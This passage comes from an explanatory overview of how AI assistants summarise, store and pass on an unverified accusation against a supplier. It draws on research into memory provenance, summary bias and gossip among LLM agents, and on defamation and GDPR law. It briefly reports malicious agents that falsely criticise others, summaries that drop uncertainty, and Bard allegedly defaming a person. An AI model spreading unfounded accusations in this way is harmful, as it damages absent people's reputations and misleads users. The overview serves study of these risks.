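Kwon had models compress 60 claims very tightly, with the source and the uncertainty either under labels like these or in brackets after the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's uncertain status 30% of the time with labels and 14% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56% of the time with labels and 41% with brackets. Labels helped least when sources disagreed, because a single source line then had to hold two people's accounts. If Dana denies the accusation, the denial should have its own entry.

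A more thorough approach is to keep the original words. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a memory that stores quotations separately from the claims drawn from them and links each claim to its quotation. It averaged 48 points on a test of long conversations, compared with 41 for the best competing system, and scored 32 compared with 21 on questions about contradictions. But this system counts a claim as supported if someone in the conversation said it. The assistant could trace "Dana lied" back to the user's message and still not know whether the colleague was right.

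The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that notes also record who wrote them, what evidence they rest on and how they have changed. In the main test in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), recording the reasons behind a conclusion was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. If the note "Dana: unreliable" is recorded as resting on one tracking page, the assistant knows to recheck it when the courier admits a mistake.

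### Whether retelling makes people sound worse or better

Models can also change the tone of a report. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had an early version of ChatGPT summarize a story, then summarize its own summary, and so on. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, it kept more of the bad events than the good ones. It also made most ambiguous details negative, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could have meant helping her or robbing her. In another story, ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, which people in the original experiment had not done. Most of the change came in the first summary, so even one summary can distort a report.

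Product reviews seem to change in the opposite direction. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a 2025 study of six small or older models, whose summaries changed the sentiment of the original review in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then picked examples with extreme changes and showed 70 people either the reviews or the summaries. Readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original review, which the university attributes to the summaries' positive framing. Because the researchers chose extreme examples, the 32-point gap shows how much a slanted summary can influence readers but doesn't measure how often this happens.

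The two studies used different models and material, and measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while the San Diego team looked at the overall tone. A summary can sound favorable and still keep the worst story, as the students' emails about Tim did in Ames and Kammrath's study. An assistant condensing twenty reviews of Dana's firm might describe the service as "generally good", leave out nine complaints about late parcels and mention one forged tracking number. That would make Dana look more punctual than the reviews suggest, and possibly less honest. Giving the number of good and bad reviews would help correct both mistakes.

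### Gossip among AI agents

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents meet in pairs and may then tell another agent what they thought of their partner. The listener summarizes this gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, based partly on the gossiper's reputation and partly on how much earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe. The listener then stores the summary and rating with the names of the gossiper and the agent described.

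A RepuNet agent would remember which colleague had accused Dana, a detail that many memory notes leave out. But the agent rates its own summary of the gossip, so if the summary omits "may", the doubt can no longer affect the rating.

RepuNet greatly increased cooperation, but gossip contributed little. In one game, agents could gain by betraying a partner, but everyone did better if all cooperated. Agents cooperated 93% of the time with the full system, 90% without gossip and 9% without RepuNet. In another scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the credibility ratings handle accusations.

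In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested accusations more directly. In their system, ALIGN, an agent decides whether to give up something to help a partner it will not meet again. The partner then posts a public message about the decision in one of five tones. Agents running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always helped each other when partners could post these messages and never did when they couldn't. When an agent refused to help, partners running on reasoning models mostly criticized the refusal, while those running on ordinary chat models mostly commented neutrally.

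Zhu and colleagues also added two malicious agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. The assistant has no such experience of Dana. The agents in ALIGN also reported on their own encounters, so the results don't show how well a model handles a story that has passed through a driver and a colleague.

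ALIGN also supports keeping the details of a complaint. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the agents' messages with ones and zeros that had no agreed meaning, and several models did worse even when the meaning was agreed. A note like "Dana: unreliable" carries hardly more information than a zero. Zhu and colleagues warn that a real system of this kind could unfairly exclude people or spread malicious defamation.

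The malicious agents faced no direct penalty for false criticism. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) proposes penalizing unfounded criticism more than unfounded praise, partly because people lose a reputation more easily than they earn one. In Prost's design for a scientific network, reviewers stake some of their own reputation on each assessment and lose it if the assessment proves unfounded.

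A penalty like this would make complaints more informative but also rarer. Suppose it cut the share of reliable suppliers who attract a complaint from 5% to 1%, and the share of unreliable ones from 50% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of a complaint would rise from 10 to 30. Among 1,000 suppliers, 900 of them reliable, 36 fewer reliable ones would be falsely accused, but buyers would lose warnings about 20 unreliable ones. A junior colleague who lost a deposit and has no receipt might be the first to keep quiet.

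In Prost's simulations, the network could rarely determine whether criticism was justified, because the evidence was seldom available. The penalty would therefore work much better for a complaint about a dispatch date, which a courier's record can confirm or refute, than for an accusation that someone is a liar.

### The law on repeating and keeping an accusation

In English and American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. Adding "a colleague says" or "allegedly" doesn't by itself remove the liability. Liability requires the statement to reach someone other than the person it describes, so a private note that only the user reads is much less risky than an email telling the customer that Dana lies. Courts also often protect honest warnings between people with a shared interest, such as two buyers in the same workshop.

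It isn't yet clear how these rules apply to a chatbot's developer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Starbuck says Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents, left the new questions about AI for later, and did not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck attributes the falsehoods to Google's own system. An assistant that repeated the colleague's accusation would raise a different question, because a person made the claim first.

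European data protection law covers keeping an accusation as well as repeating it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about living people, including opinions of them, unless someone uses it for purely personal or household purposes. A workshop's notes on its suppliers would not be exempt. The GDPR's duty of accuracy applies to praise too, unlike the American rule that makes background-checking agencies confirm some bad reports.

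Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Dana can ask for a copy of the data and any available information about its source (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16), and have its use restricted while someone checks a disputed point (Article 18). Whoever is responsible for the data must pass corrections on to everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (Article 19). With some exceptions, they must also tell Dana that they hold data they got from someone else (Article 14), because Dana might otherwise never know there was anything to correct.

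The wording of a note affects whether it is accurate. "In March, a colleague said that Dana may have lied" is accurate if the colleague said so, even if Dana was honest, but "Dana is a liar" would then be false. A company also needs good records to meet its duty to pass on corrections, since it can't correct another agent's supplier list if it doesn't know that its assistant sent the accusation there.

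### What the developers' rules leave open

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* both ask for honesty about uncertainty, so an assistant that followed them carefully would keep the word "may" when it summarized the colleague's remark. If Claude suspects wrongdoing, the constitution asks it to raise concerns or decline to help, and for now to avoid reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. The *Model Spec* says OpenAI's models should not take it upon themselves to enforce the law or morality, including by whistleblowing. Under either set of rules, an assistant should not write to Dana's other customers on its own initiative.

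The documents give much less guidance on subtler uses of an accusation. They don't specify what a note accusing an absent person should contain, when it should expire, or whether the assistant should seek that person's side before saving it. They also have no specific rule for an assistant that makes no report but ranks Dana last on every list of suppliers because of an old note.
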